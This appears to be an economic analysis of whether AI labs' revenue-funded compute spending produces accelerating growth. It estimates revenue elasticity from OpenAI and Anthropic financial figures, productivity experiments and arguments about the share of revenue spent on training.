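Epoch AI sets prices aside, but a company that quadruples its output usually has to charge less to sell it all. How much less depends on the elasticity of demand (η), the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. With a constant η, price falls as output to the power −1/η, so revenue rises as output to the power 1 − 1/η. Since output rises as the square of compute when *c* is 1,

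ε = 2(1 − 1/η)

This is above 1 only if η is above 2.

Suppose a company sells 100 units of output at $1 each and then doubles its compute, which gives it 400 units to sell. If η is 3, it can sell them all at about $0.63 each. Revenue rises from $100 to $252, so ε is 1.33. If η is 1.5, the price has to fall to about $0.40. Revenue rises to only $159, so ε is 0.67. Growth accelerates only in the first case, where doubling compute more than doubles revenue.

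For other values of *c*, the 2 in the formula becomes 1 + *c*, and η must be above (1 + *c*)/*c*. At *c* = 0.48, this threshold is about 3.1. If extra training adds nothing and the company only runs more copies, no η is high enough, because extra copies of the same model always sell for less.

The Jevons paradox requires only that η be above 1, so evidence that cheaper AI leads customers to spend more doesn't show that the loop accelerates. For instance, Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. It quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who calls this the Jevons paradox. But the two figures cover different periods, and the models also improved, so η can't be calculated from them.

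Demirer and colleagues made a more careful estimate. They compared the daily sales of companies that offered the same open-weight model on OpenRouter at different prices. Because the model was identical, its quality couldn't explain the differences in sales. A 1 per cent lower price was associated with 1.11 per cent more tokens sold. Some of those extra sales came at the expense of rival sellers, so η for the whole market should be lower still. Even if η were 1.11, ε would be only 0.2.

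Other evidence also suggests that existing customers care fairly little about price. Anthropic's report on how businesses use Claude found that the most common tasks tend to cost more than the rarer ones, and concluded that capability matters more than cost. *State of AI* estimates that a 10 per cent lower price increases use by only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent across the models on OpenRouter. That figure is probably much too low as an estimate of η, because better models both cost more and attract more users.

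The long-run η could be considerably higher, since firms need time to find new uses for cheap AI. Crediting falling prices with all the growth in revenue gives a generous estimate. Growth rates from You and Bye imply that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose about 42-fold between the end of 2023 and August 2026. If prices fell tenfold over that time, η would be 2.6 and ε about 1.2. But token prices understate the fall, because a token from a newer model is worth more. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. With a thousandfold fall, η would be 1.5 and ε about 0.7.

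The thousandfold figure fits the formula better because Epoch AI's measure of output includes quality, though it may overstate the price fall for customers who always buy the best model. Neither calculation accounts for customers who would have started using AI even at constant prices, so both probably overestimate η. Falling prices seem likely to keep ε below 1, but the long-run evidence is too rough to rule out a higher value.

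A single company can face a higher η than the market as a whole because it can win customers from its rivals. That helps it only if the rivals don't also expand and cut prices.

### Experiments on compute and productivity

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the Yale economist Ali Merali measured the link from compute to economic output more directly, by randomly assigning workers models of different sizes. Merali tested 300 professional translators on 1,800 short tasks. Each worked with one of 13 models or with none, and earned a bonus for translations that expert graders marked highly. A tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per task by 12.3 per cent and raised earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 16.1 per cent.

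If customers paid in proportion to those earnings, ε would be 0.06. But they pay for what the model adds, which can grow faster than the worker's total output. The translators took about 601 seconds per task without AI and 414 seconds with it, a saving of 187 seconds. Cutting the 414 seconds by another 12.3 per cent would increase the saving by 27 per cent, to 238 seconds. That implies an ε of 0.10, still far below 1.

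Merali's second *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used the same design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of progress in models cut the time by 8 per cent. Using ten times as much compute cut it by about 6 per cent, but the p-value was 0.31, so an effect at least this large would appear fairly often by chance even if compute made no difference. Merali's split of the yearly gain, 56 per cent from compute and 44 per cent from better algorithms, is therefore also very uncertain.

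When the models worked alone on analysis and writing, tenfold compute raised their quality grades by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, and the best scored above 6. But people who used the models scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved weak models' answers and made strong models' answers worse. A company may struggle to charge more for a better assistant if its customers' work doesn't improve, but it might earn much more from a model that can work alone.

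These experiments measured the size of the gain more reliably than how it changes as compute grows. In the translation study, Merali fitted a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same $0.19 a minute, as in the first row of the table of candidate relations. On that line, the percentage gain shrinks with each tenfold increase. But Merali chose the straight line, and 13 models are too few to rule out a gentle upward curve.

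Both studies probably understate what customers would now pay for. Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, which summarizes the two, notes that participants in the later experiment could only chat with the models, which couldn't run code or use other tools. The tasks were also short and the same for every model, so the results exclude any revenue from work that only a newer model can do. Merali plans to repeat the experiments on machine learning research and scientific projects that take several days.

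## Deciding how much revenue goes into training the next model

AI companies divide their compute between serving customers, which earns money now, and training, which earns nothing until the next model goes on sale. A company that stopped training would soon fall behind its rivals. The best split depends mainly on the revenue elasticity ε.

### The most profitable share

Suppose revenue is a power law in training spending *T*, so that *R* = *A* *T*^ε with *A* constant, and ignore serving costs for now. Profit is then *A* *T*^ε − *T*. One more dollar of training brings in ε*R*/*T* dollars of revenue. The company should keep spending until that return falls to one dollar, which happens at

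*T* = ε*R*

Training should therefore take a share ε of revenue. Here is an invented company with ε = 0.5, in billions of dollars:

| Training | Revenue | Profit | Training as share of revenue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 25% |
| 50 | 141 | 91 | 35% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 283 | 83 | 71% |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 100% |

This company would lose less than a fifth of its profit if it spent half or twice the best budget on training, so firms could spend very different amounts without any making a serious mistake.

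If serving takes a fixed fraction of revenue, the same calculation applies to gross profit, and training should take a share ε of gross profit. If ε is 0.5 and the gross margin (gross profit divided by revenue) is 60 per cent, training gets 30 per cent of revenue.

The rule fails once ε reaches 1, the threshold at which the loop starts to accelerate. At ε = 1, every training dollar earns the same amount, so the company should spend either nothing or all it can raise. Above 1, each dollar earns more than the one before. A small training run may lose money, but beyond a certain size profit rises without limit, so the company should again spend all it can raise.

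Heavy spending doesn't prove that ε is that high, though, because the gross profit in the rule is what the *new* model will earn. If a company expects the new model to earn three times its current gross profit and ε is 0.5, it should spend 150 per cent of its current gross profit and borrow the difference. The company in Amodei's $1 billion and $10 billion example spends 3.3 times its current gross profit. If it expects that profit to rise tenfold, this is the right amount to spend even if ε is only a third.

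### Amodei's argument for a middling share

Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half goes to serving customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half goes to training models. Gross profit is therefore $100 billion, and $50 billion is left after training. Spending half of gross profit on training is the best budget if ε is 0.5.

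Patel objected that Amodei was treating the 50 per cent share for training as a given. He argued that if more compute brings faster progress, the company should spend more than half on training and forgo the profit. Amodei replied that going from 50 to 70 per cent would make the model only 1.4 times larger. With log-linear returns, each dollar of the extra $20 billion would be worth much less, and the company might do better to spend it on serving customers or hiring engineers. Amodei concluded that firms would settle on a middle share, "not 5%, not 95%", and said that half was only an illustration.

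The extra $20 billion pays for itself only if ε is at least 0.54, because gross profit must rise from $100 billion to $120 billion, which requires 1.4^ε to be at least 1.2. At 0.5 the company loses about $2 billion on the larger model, and at 0.8 it gains about $11 billion. Amodei's conclusion therefore holds for only some plausible values of ε.

This assumes the company can also buy more compute to serve the extra demand. If its total compute is fixed at $100 billion, the larger model leaves only $30 billion for serving, and revenue per dollar of serving compute must rise 67 per cent to keep total revenue level. That would take an elasticity of about 1.5. Amodei's case is therefore much stronger in the short run, when a company can't add data centres.

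Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reaches a middling share by another route. Better training can reduce the compute needed to serve a customer equally well. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference might get the same performance from 10 and 10, and cut its total from 101 units to 20. In general, if multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the company divide inference compute by 10^α, the cheapest split gives training the share

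α / (α + β)

If using ten times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference tenfold, training should get half of the total, and if it cuts inference compute only threefold, training should get about a third. One would need ten times as much compute as the other only if the trade-off were very lopsided, and the evidence Epoch AI reviews doesn't suggest it is. The formula assumes companies know their future demand, but they don't know it.

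A stable middling training share requires each point of capability to *multiply* revenue, a step that Amodei's argument leaves out. Log-linear returns alone are a good reason not to spend 95 per cent on training, but they don't rule out spending 5 per cent. If each point instead added the same number of dollars, ε would be 0.43 divided by the capability score, or 0.11 at a score of 4 and 0.05 at a score of 9, and the best training share would keep shrinking as models improved.

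### Demand forecasts and competition

Patel also argued that the returns could remain very high even while diminishing, if the company is buying a genius. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more than $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. The point about competitors seems to be the stronger objection. Suppose ε is 0.4 for the industry as a whole but 0.8 for one company acting alone, because half of its gain comes from taking rivals' customers. Each company then has a reason to spend 80 per cent of its gross profit on training, although 40 per cent would earn the industry more.

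Amodei's main reply was that profit in this business comes from errors in forecasting demand. A company orders its compute first, and demand then determines how much is left for research. The table, in billions of dollars, extends the $100 billion example to years when customers want less or more than expected.

| Compute that customers use | Revenue | Left for training | Profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
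| 30 | 90 | 70 | −10 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 210 | 30 | 110 |

Weak demand produces a loss and a better next model. Strong demand produces a large profit but leaves research short of resources, so on this account a profitable year doesn't mean the company has chosen to stop investing. The reply explains why profit varies around a target, but it doesn't answer Patel's question of why the target should be half.

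Anthropic's 2026 results fit only part of this account. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. In the third, it made an operating loss because of expensive short-term compute, which made up about half of the $9.9 billion compute bill that Sacra reports. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent that quarter, according to Nolan. A company that underestimates demand can therefore protect its research by renting more compute, but it then gives up some of the profit that Amodei's account predicts.

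Overestimating demand is the greater danger. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its committed spending no matter how little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic also says in the filing that it expects its revenue growth to slow over time.

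Sometimes a company can't spend as much on compute as it would like. A commenter on the forum essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* estimated that Anthropic's revenue, then about $44 billion a year, could pay for 3 to 4 gigawatts of compute, more than the company physically had. Such a company may report a profit simply because it can't buy more chips.

Amodei also replied that competition will push up firms' research budgets, but he expects only three or four firms to survive because entry costs so much, as in cloud computing. He compared the result to a Cournot equilibrium, in which each firm chooses how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given, and margins stay above zero. Patel asked why, in that case, the three leading firms were losing money. Amodei answered that their gross margins were already very positive, but the cost of scaling up hid this.

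A positive gross margin may still be too small to cover training. A company that spends as much on training as on serving needs a gross margin above 50 per cent to make a profit. In the textbook Cournot model with *n* equal firms selling the same product, the margin is 1/(*n*η), where η is the market's elasticity of demand. Three firms would need η below about 0.67 to have margins above 50 per cent, and at η = 1.5 their margins would be only 22 per cent. Amodei expects higher margins than this kind of model implies because Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, an argument based on differentiation rather than the number of firms. Even with the margins the Cournot model predicts, firms could spend all their gross profit on a research race.

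### A fuller model of the training budget

Hao and Merrill calculate the best training budget for a monopolist, which lets them leave out competition. The firm chooses the number of parameters *n*, the number of training tokens *d*, and the number of tokens *t* that it sells. Training takes about 6*nd* operations and serving takes 2*nt*. If a dollar buys *E* operations, the total cost is (6*nd* + 2*nt*)/*E*. The price of a token rises with the model's quality and falls with the number sold. The scarcer of parameters and data limits quality, so the firm increases both together.

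In the compute-bound case, data is plentiful and only cost limits the firm. By default, Hao and Merrill assume that price rises with the logarithm of quality. If algorithms stay the same, model size, training data and training spending can then each grow at most in proportion to *E*. If price instead rises in proportion to quality, spending can grow as fast as *E*^1.86. When they add recent progress in algorithms, their limits on yearly growth are 4.1-fold under the first price assumption and 7.6-fold under the second.

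These limits are loose, and Hao and Merrill think tighter ones are possible. Serving costs become relatively small in this model as chips improve, and solving for the best budget without them gives the static rule again, in which training takes a share ε of revenue. When price is proportional to quality, ε is about 0.3 and the best budget grows about 5.5-fold a year. In the default case, ε falls towards zero and the best budget rises by a roughly constant dollar amount each year, far slower than fourfold growth.

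Spending in this model therefore grows because chips and algorithms keep improving, not because the loop accelerates by itself. For ε to reach 1, price would have to rise as roughly the 3.3rd power of quality, but Hao and Merrill assume it rises at most in proportion to quality. They acknowledge that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might choose a steeper curve. They find Altman's claim about super-exponential value poorly defined, though their model allows investment to grow exponentially as long as efficiency keeps improving and data doesn't run out.

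In the data-bound case, the firm has only *D* tokens to train on, and the best training budget is proportional to *D*²/*E*. A fixed amount of data supports a model of fixed size, so the training run takes a fixed number of operations, and better chips only make it cheaper. If *E* rises 1.37-fold a year and *D* stays the same, the budget should shrink by 27 per cent a year. The data supply would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year to justify fivefold yearly growth in training compute. It is unclear how well this case describes companies that now generate much of their training data through reinforcement learning.

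### What companies have spent

Companies have recently spent much more on research than the static rule would justify without growth. Sevilla and colleagues estimate GPT-5's gross profit at about $2 billion. At ε = 0.5, that would justify spending $1 billion on training, a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before the launch.

Salaries, marketing and office costs outside research took most of the $2 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before any research spending. It also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue. Free users accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of its serving compute in 2025. Counting free use as advertising would put that year's gross margin on paying customers at about 66 per cent, instead of 33 per cent. Even so, research and development cost about $15 billion, 1.7 times the gross profit at the higher margin.

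*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* argues that rising training costs will be hard to earn back because open-source competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months. Under the static rule, a shorter model life reduces the best training budget in proportion to the gross profit it removes. Sevilla and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because they think models can stay competitive for longer than GPT-5 did.

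Epoch AI has broken down spending at three companies. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

| Company | Period | R&D share of compute spending | R&D compute as share of revenue |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 91% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 79% | 268% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 678% |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was thus at the 95 per cent that Amodei considered implausible. It had only $27 million of revenue in those six months, and a young company with few customers has little demand to serve. Amodei's argument is about an industry in equilibrium, so Z.ai's example doesn't refute it.

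*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 40 cents in early 2025. In the first half of 2026 it had $16.3 billion of revenue and $2.4 billion of serving costs, a gross margin of 85 per cent, which Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* presents as an answer to doubters. Research and development took $9.7 billion, or 70 per cent of gross profit. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs, but it must include other spending, because *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a lower total for all the company's compute.

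The year before, research compute alone had cost 2.3 times Anthropic's gross profit. Neither figure is enough to determine ε, because the right amount to spend also depends on expected growth. Spending 70 per cent of gross profit is right at ε = 0.7 if the company expects no growth, and at ε = 0.35 if it expects gross profit to double by the time the new model goes on sale.

### What the reinvestment share changes

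The static rule also gives a reason to hold the reinvestment share fixed in a model of the loop. If ε, the gross margin and expected growth stay the same, the best share doesn't depend on the company's size.

Raising the share of revenue spent on the next model speeds up spending growth only temporarily. Suppose a self-funded company has ε = 0.5 and background revenue growth (*h*) of 2, so its spending rises fourfold with each model generation. If it permanently doubles the share, the next rises are 8-fold, 5.7-fold, 4.8-fold and 4.4-fold, and they continue back towards fourfold, so the long-run growth rate is unchanged. The company ends up with four times the compute it would otherwise have had. On a score that gains one point per tenfold increase in compute, that adds 0.6 points, which could be enough to beat a rival.

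At ε = 1 with no background growth, doubling the share permanently doubles the factor by which spending rises each generation, but that factor then stays constant. When ε is above 1, doubling the share makes spending accelerate sooner and can return a shrinking company to growth. At ε = 1.3, a company whose spending was about to fall by 20 per cent could double its share and see spending rise 1.6-fold instead, then 1.8-fold and 2.2-fold in the next two generations. The share determines whether this company is large enough to accelerate, but only because ε is already above 1.

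## Estimating the revenue elasticity from company figures

The simplest way to estimate the revenue elasticity ε is to take a company's revenue and compute at two dates and credit the extra compute with all of the extra revenue:

ε = ln(growth factor of revenue) / ln(growth factor of compute)

This gives a naive estimate, because revenue also grows for other reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released enough figures for the calculation, and the resulting estimates differ widely.

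### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

Friar measures OpenAI's compute by the electrical power it uses, in gigawatts.

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2bn |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6bn |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20bn |

Over the two years, OpenAI's revenue rose tenfold and its compute rose 9.5-fold, so ε is ln 10 / ln 9.5, or 1.02. The first year alone gives 1.00 and the second 1.04. Taken at face value, these estimates put OpenAI's loop almost exactly at the threshold where growth starts to accelerate.

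The inputs are too rough to show which side of the threshold ε is on. The 0.2 gigawatt figure is rounded and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which alone moves ε between 0.91 and 1.14. Mixing definitions of revenue causes a larger error. According to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, well below the $20 billion run rate because revenue grew so much during the year. Comparing the audited figure with the $2 billion run rate for 2023 would give an ε of 0.83.

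More recent dollar figures, like the gigawatt figures, give a naive ε of about 1. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Its revenue run rate also tripled, from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, by You and Bye's count.

### Anthropic's much higher figure

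*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) found that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its quarterly revenue rose 12.3-fold in the year to that quarter, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. The naive ε is ln 12.3 / ln 4, or 1.8. If that were the true elasticity, ten times the compute would bring in more than 60 times the revenue.

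Shorter periods show how unstable this estimate is. The table gives figures from Anthropic's filings in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals reported by EconoTimes minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Naive ε since the previous quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | – |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
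| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 0.67 |

Customers' response to better models can't have weakened by almost two thirds in three months. A naive ε above 1 means only that revenue grew faster than compute spending, which lowers compute's share of revenue. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that this share rose from 48 to 58 per cent in the third quarter, so the naive ε had to be below 1.

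Some of the drop comes from the high price of the $5 billion of short-term compute in the third-quarter bill. Suppose that compute cost twice the usual price, and that Anthropic paid the usual price for everything in the second quarter. Anthropic would then have received about $7.4 billion of compute in the third quarter, valued at the usual price, and the naive ε would be 1.4 instead of 0.67.

### Revenue also buys compute

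In a revenue-funded compute loop, causation runs in both directions. If a company spends a constant share of its revenue on compute and the price of compute doesn't change, its compute grows exactly as fast as its revenue. The naive estimate of ε is then 1, whatever its true value.

For example, two companies could both triple their revenue and compute every year but have different true values of ε. With flat compute, revenue would have grown 2.2-fold a year at the first company, where ε is 0.3, but only 1.1-fold at the second, where ε is 0.9. Nobody could tell the companies apart from three rows of figures like OpenAI's, although the first company's loop is far weaker.

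OpenAI's compute spending looks a lot like a steady multiple of its revenue. If its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is triple the 2025 budget, it spent about $17 billion in 2025, when its audited revenue was $13 billion. Its mid-2026 revenue run rate is a little over $40 billion. In both years it spends about $1.30 on compute per dollar of revenue, and investors make up the difference. An elasticity estimate of 1.02 is very weak evidence about how revenue responds to compute, since a steady budget rule would produce almost the same number.

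Executives at the two companies have described causation in opposite directions. Friar believes that more compute in those years would have brought faster adoption and more revenue. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a New York Times report in which Amodei said Anthropic's rapid growth had greatly increased its need for compute. Both can be right, because a company with more demand than it can serve will order more compute to meet that demand, and will earn more if it gets it.

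Even with long lead times, demand can affect how much compute a company buys. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), so this quarter's sales can't have caused most of this quarter's compute. But a company that expects good sales next year orders more compute now, and if its forecast is right, compute and sales will still rise together. The effect of demand is even clearer in the short-term contracts, which Anthropic signed because demand was higher than it had expected.

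### Compute for serving customers

Friar writes that OpenAI's "ability to serve customers" tracks its available compute. This claim about capacity would be true even if OpenAI's models had never improved. A company that sells twice as many tokens from the same model needs roughly twice as much compute, so the part of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts that serves customers will necessarily track revenue.

Adding capacity raises revenue while a company is turning customers away, but after that the company can sell extra copies of the same model only at lower prices. The loop depends much more on whether training compute produces a model that customers will pay more for.

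Serving compute explains less of Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending, which relies on projections from near the end of the year, implies about $2.7 billion for the full year. On an annual basis, serving costs therefore rose at most 2.2-fold while revenue rose about sevenfold.

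Anthropic earned more than three times as much revenue per dollar of serving compute as it had the year before. Better models may have let it charge more, which would count towards ε. But if better algorithms and cheaper chips made each request cheaper to answer, that part of the gain belongs in background revenue growth (*h*). The filings don't show how much of the gain came from each.

### How much growth would have come anyway

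OpenAI's revenue rose 3.33-fold in 2025 and its compute rose 3.17-fold. Suppose revenue would have doubled even with flat compute, because more people heard about ChatGPT and more companies approved it for their staff. The extra compute then explains only the remaining 1.67-fold rise, and the estimate of ε falls from 1.04 to 0.44.

The table repeats the calculation for several rates of background growth, with *h* measured over a year.

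| Background growth (*h*) | ε for OpenAI, 2025 | ε for Anthropic, year to third quarter of 2026 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 1.04 | 1.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.52 |
| 2.0 | 0.44 | 1.31 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 3.0 | 0.09 | 1.02 |

Background growth of just over 5 per cent a year is enough to bring ε below 1 for OpenAI, but for Anthropic it would have to be more than threefold a year. That is a high rate, though *h* for a single company includes any customers it wins from rivals for reasons other than its own additional compute.

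Friar's essay gives good reasons to think that OpenAI's background growth was well above 5 per cent. It names "practical adoption" as the company's focus for 2026, meaning that people and firms don't yet use much of what the models can already do. If so, revenue can grow for some time as they catch up. The essay also describes newer ways of making money from the same technology, such as workplace subscriptions, advertising and commissions on shopping. Showing adverts to people who already use a product for free raises revenue with hardly any change in compute.

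It seems likely, then, that OpenAI's true ε in these years was clearly below 1. The evidence for a more exact figure is poor because nobody outside the company has a measurement of *h*.

### Gigawatts, dollars and operations

The calculations for OpenAI and Anthropic also use different units. A gigawatt of new chips does more computing than a gigawatt of old ones, so growth in power understates growth in compute. OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts and keeps them for several years, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts each year's added power to compute separately, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time.

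The same method gives a rough estimate if we assume that each year's new chips do 1.4 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's. If one gigawatt of 2023 chips counts as one unit of compute, OpenAI had 0.2 units in 2023. It added 0.4 gigawatts in 2024, worth 0.56 units, and 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, worth 2.55 units. On this estimate, its compute grew about 17-fold over the two years instead of 9.5-fold, which lowers the naive ε from 1.02 to 0.82.

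Even a count of operations doesn't settle the value of ε, because the estimate depends on which kind of computing capacity is measured. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their basic computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A company that tripled its revenue while its hardware improved at those rates would have a naive ε of 0.72 by the first measure and 1.15 by the second. The same business would therefore seem to have a slowing loop by one measure and an accelerating loop by the other.

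The choice matters even more for training. If Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's figure is typical, the final training run behind a leading model grew less than fivefold in three years. Dividing the industry's revenue growth by that would give an ε well above 2, but it would leave out the experiments that made the final run possible. Dollars are the best unit for testing whether the loop pays for itself, if we correct for changes in the price of compute, while operations are better for comparing the result with scaling laws.

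### Winning customers from a rival

Anthropic overtook OpenAI during 2026, so part of its growth may have come at OpenAI's expense. You and Bye combine the two companies' revenue to remove this effect.

In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion, or 30 per cent of the combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic had kept that share over the following year, its revenue would have risen 5.8-fold instead of 12.3-fold, and its naive ε would be 1.3 instead of 1.8. The gain in share accounts for about half of Anthropic's new revenue. Much of that was probably new demand that either company could have won, rather than revenue taken from OpenAI, which tripled its revenue over the same period.

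The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only the part that the platform passes on. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's (You and Bye). If cloud platforms always handled the same fraction of Anthropic's sales, the overstatement would cancel out and would not affect ε. If that fraction rose, Anthropic's revenue would appear to grow faster than it did.

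### The combined record and two ways to read it

The table's last column assumes that the two companies' combined compute spending grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, as You's figures suggest.

| Date | Combined run rate | Yearly growth since the previous date | Naive ε |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1bn | – | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5bn | 3.1-fold | 0.8–1.0 |
| Start of 2026 | $30bn | 4.7-fold | 1.1–1.4 |
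| August 2026 | $105bn | 7.5-fold | 1.5–1.8 |

Revenue growth sped up while compute spending kept to a fairly steady trend, so the naive ε rose. You and Bye consider two explanations.

Under the first interpretation, revenue growth in 2026 was a temporary spurt after coding agents crossed a threshold, as ChatGPT had earlier, and growth will slow as the market for coding agents fills. An ε measured across such a threshold is much too high for the years after it.

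Under the second, growth continues because AI is on its way to automating much of the economy, and each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption. You and Bye point out that if the companies' revenue tripled every year, it would equal the size of today's world economy in about six years. They use this calculation to show how much is at stake in each further year of such growth, and don't treat it as a reasonable forecast.

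The choice between these readings depends partly on how much growth comes from better models and how much from diffusion, the gradual spread of existing ones. You and Bye think diffusion contributes a lot. If combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and models then stop improving, they still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually. Diffusion alone would then raise revenue 3.3-fold, which is about 1.5-fold a year if it took three years and about 1.8-fold a year if it took two.

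### What the autumn filings add

Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculates from the company's second amended filing that its run rate reached about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, up from about $71 billion a month earlier. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Usage fees made up 79 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so one busy month has a large effect on the run rate.

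The run rate is higher than the third quarter's annualised revenue of $68 billion mainly because it covers a later period. The quarter's midpoint was in mid-August, about two months before the midpoint of the 28-day window. A rise from $68 billion to $81 billion in two months, if sustained, would multiply revenue by 2.9 in a year.

Month-to-month growth has been erratic. You and Bye cite a reported run rate of $65 billion at the end of July. If Anthropic defined it the same way, the run rate rose 9 per cent over August and September together, and then 14 per cent in October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) attributes the weak third quarter mostly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', and expects growth to pick up in the fourth. Users disliked several releases of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. October's jump fits that explanation, though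 summer holidays may also have reduced usage. If relative quality moved revenue, Anthropic's own compute explains only part of the change, because its revenue also depends on what OpenAI and Google release.

OpenAI hasn't published a comparable figure for October. If it kept tripling yearly from $40 billion in August, the two companies had a combined run rate of roughly $130 billion at the end of October. That is 4.3 times the level at the start of the year, or about 5.8-fold annualized, which is still faster than in 2025. But growth since the $105 billion figure has slowed to around 2.4-fold a year. The naive ε for those months is about 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 for the first part of the year.

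Over the full ten months, the true ε would be below 1 if background growth exceeded about 1.5- to 1.9-fold a year. The guess about diffusion by You and Bye implies nearly that much background growth, before counting better algorithms or cheaper chips. The combined record is therefore compatible with a loop that would slow down without outside help, even though revenue grew faster than compute. Telling a spurt from lasting growth would take several more quarters of data.

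The number of Anthropic customers who spend at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, almost exactly in line with revenue. This count can't show whether growth came from new customers adopting Claude or from existing ones paying more for better models, because an existing customer whose bill rises from $50,000 to $150,000 also joins the count.

### Why Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in a quarter

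Anthropic's third-quarter revenue covered all but $567 million of its operating costs, which included $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure. Its net loss of $23.3 billion therefore doesn't show that compute costs have outrun revenue.

Nearly all the rest was an accounting charge of $21.9 billion, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) traces to convertible notes, derivatives and SAFEs. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, and a SAFE is an agreement to give an investor shares later in return for money now. Suppose an investor holds a note worth 1 per cent of a company valued at $100 billion. If the valuation doubles, the note's value rises from $1 billion to $2 billion, and the company has to record the extra $1 billion as an expense even though it hasn't paid anyone.

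The loss therefore grew because investors valued Anthropic more highly. Mowshowitz attributes a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year to a similar revaluation, in a period when the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Revenue, compute spending and operating profit are the useful numbers for analysing the loop. The net loss is nearly irrelevant, and if anything a rising valuation makes the next model easier to finance.

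### Data that would identify ε

Revenue figures for each model would help most. Companies sell models of different sizes at the same time, so one could compare what customers spend on each at a single date, when general awareness of AI is the same for all. This would remove much of the revenue growth that comes from the passage of time. The comparison would also need the compute used to develop each model, because a model can earn more thanks to a better training method rather than more compute.

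Revenue from older models after a new release matters just as much because the new model takes some of their customers. Suppose a company's only model earns $10 billion a year. The company releases a successor trained with ten times the compute, and a year later the successor earns $18 billion and the old model earns $4 billion. Total revenue has risen to $22 billion, which gives a naive ε of 0.34. But if the old model's revenue would have grown to $14 billion without the release, the successor added only $8 billion, and ε is 0.20.

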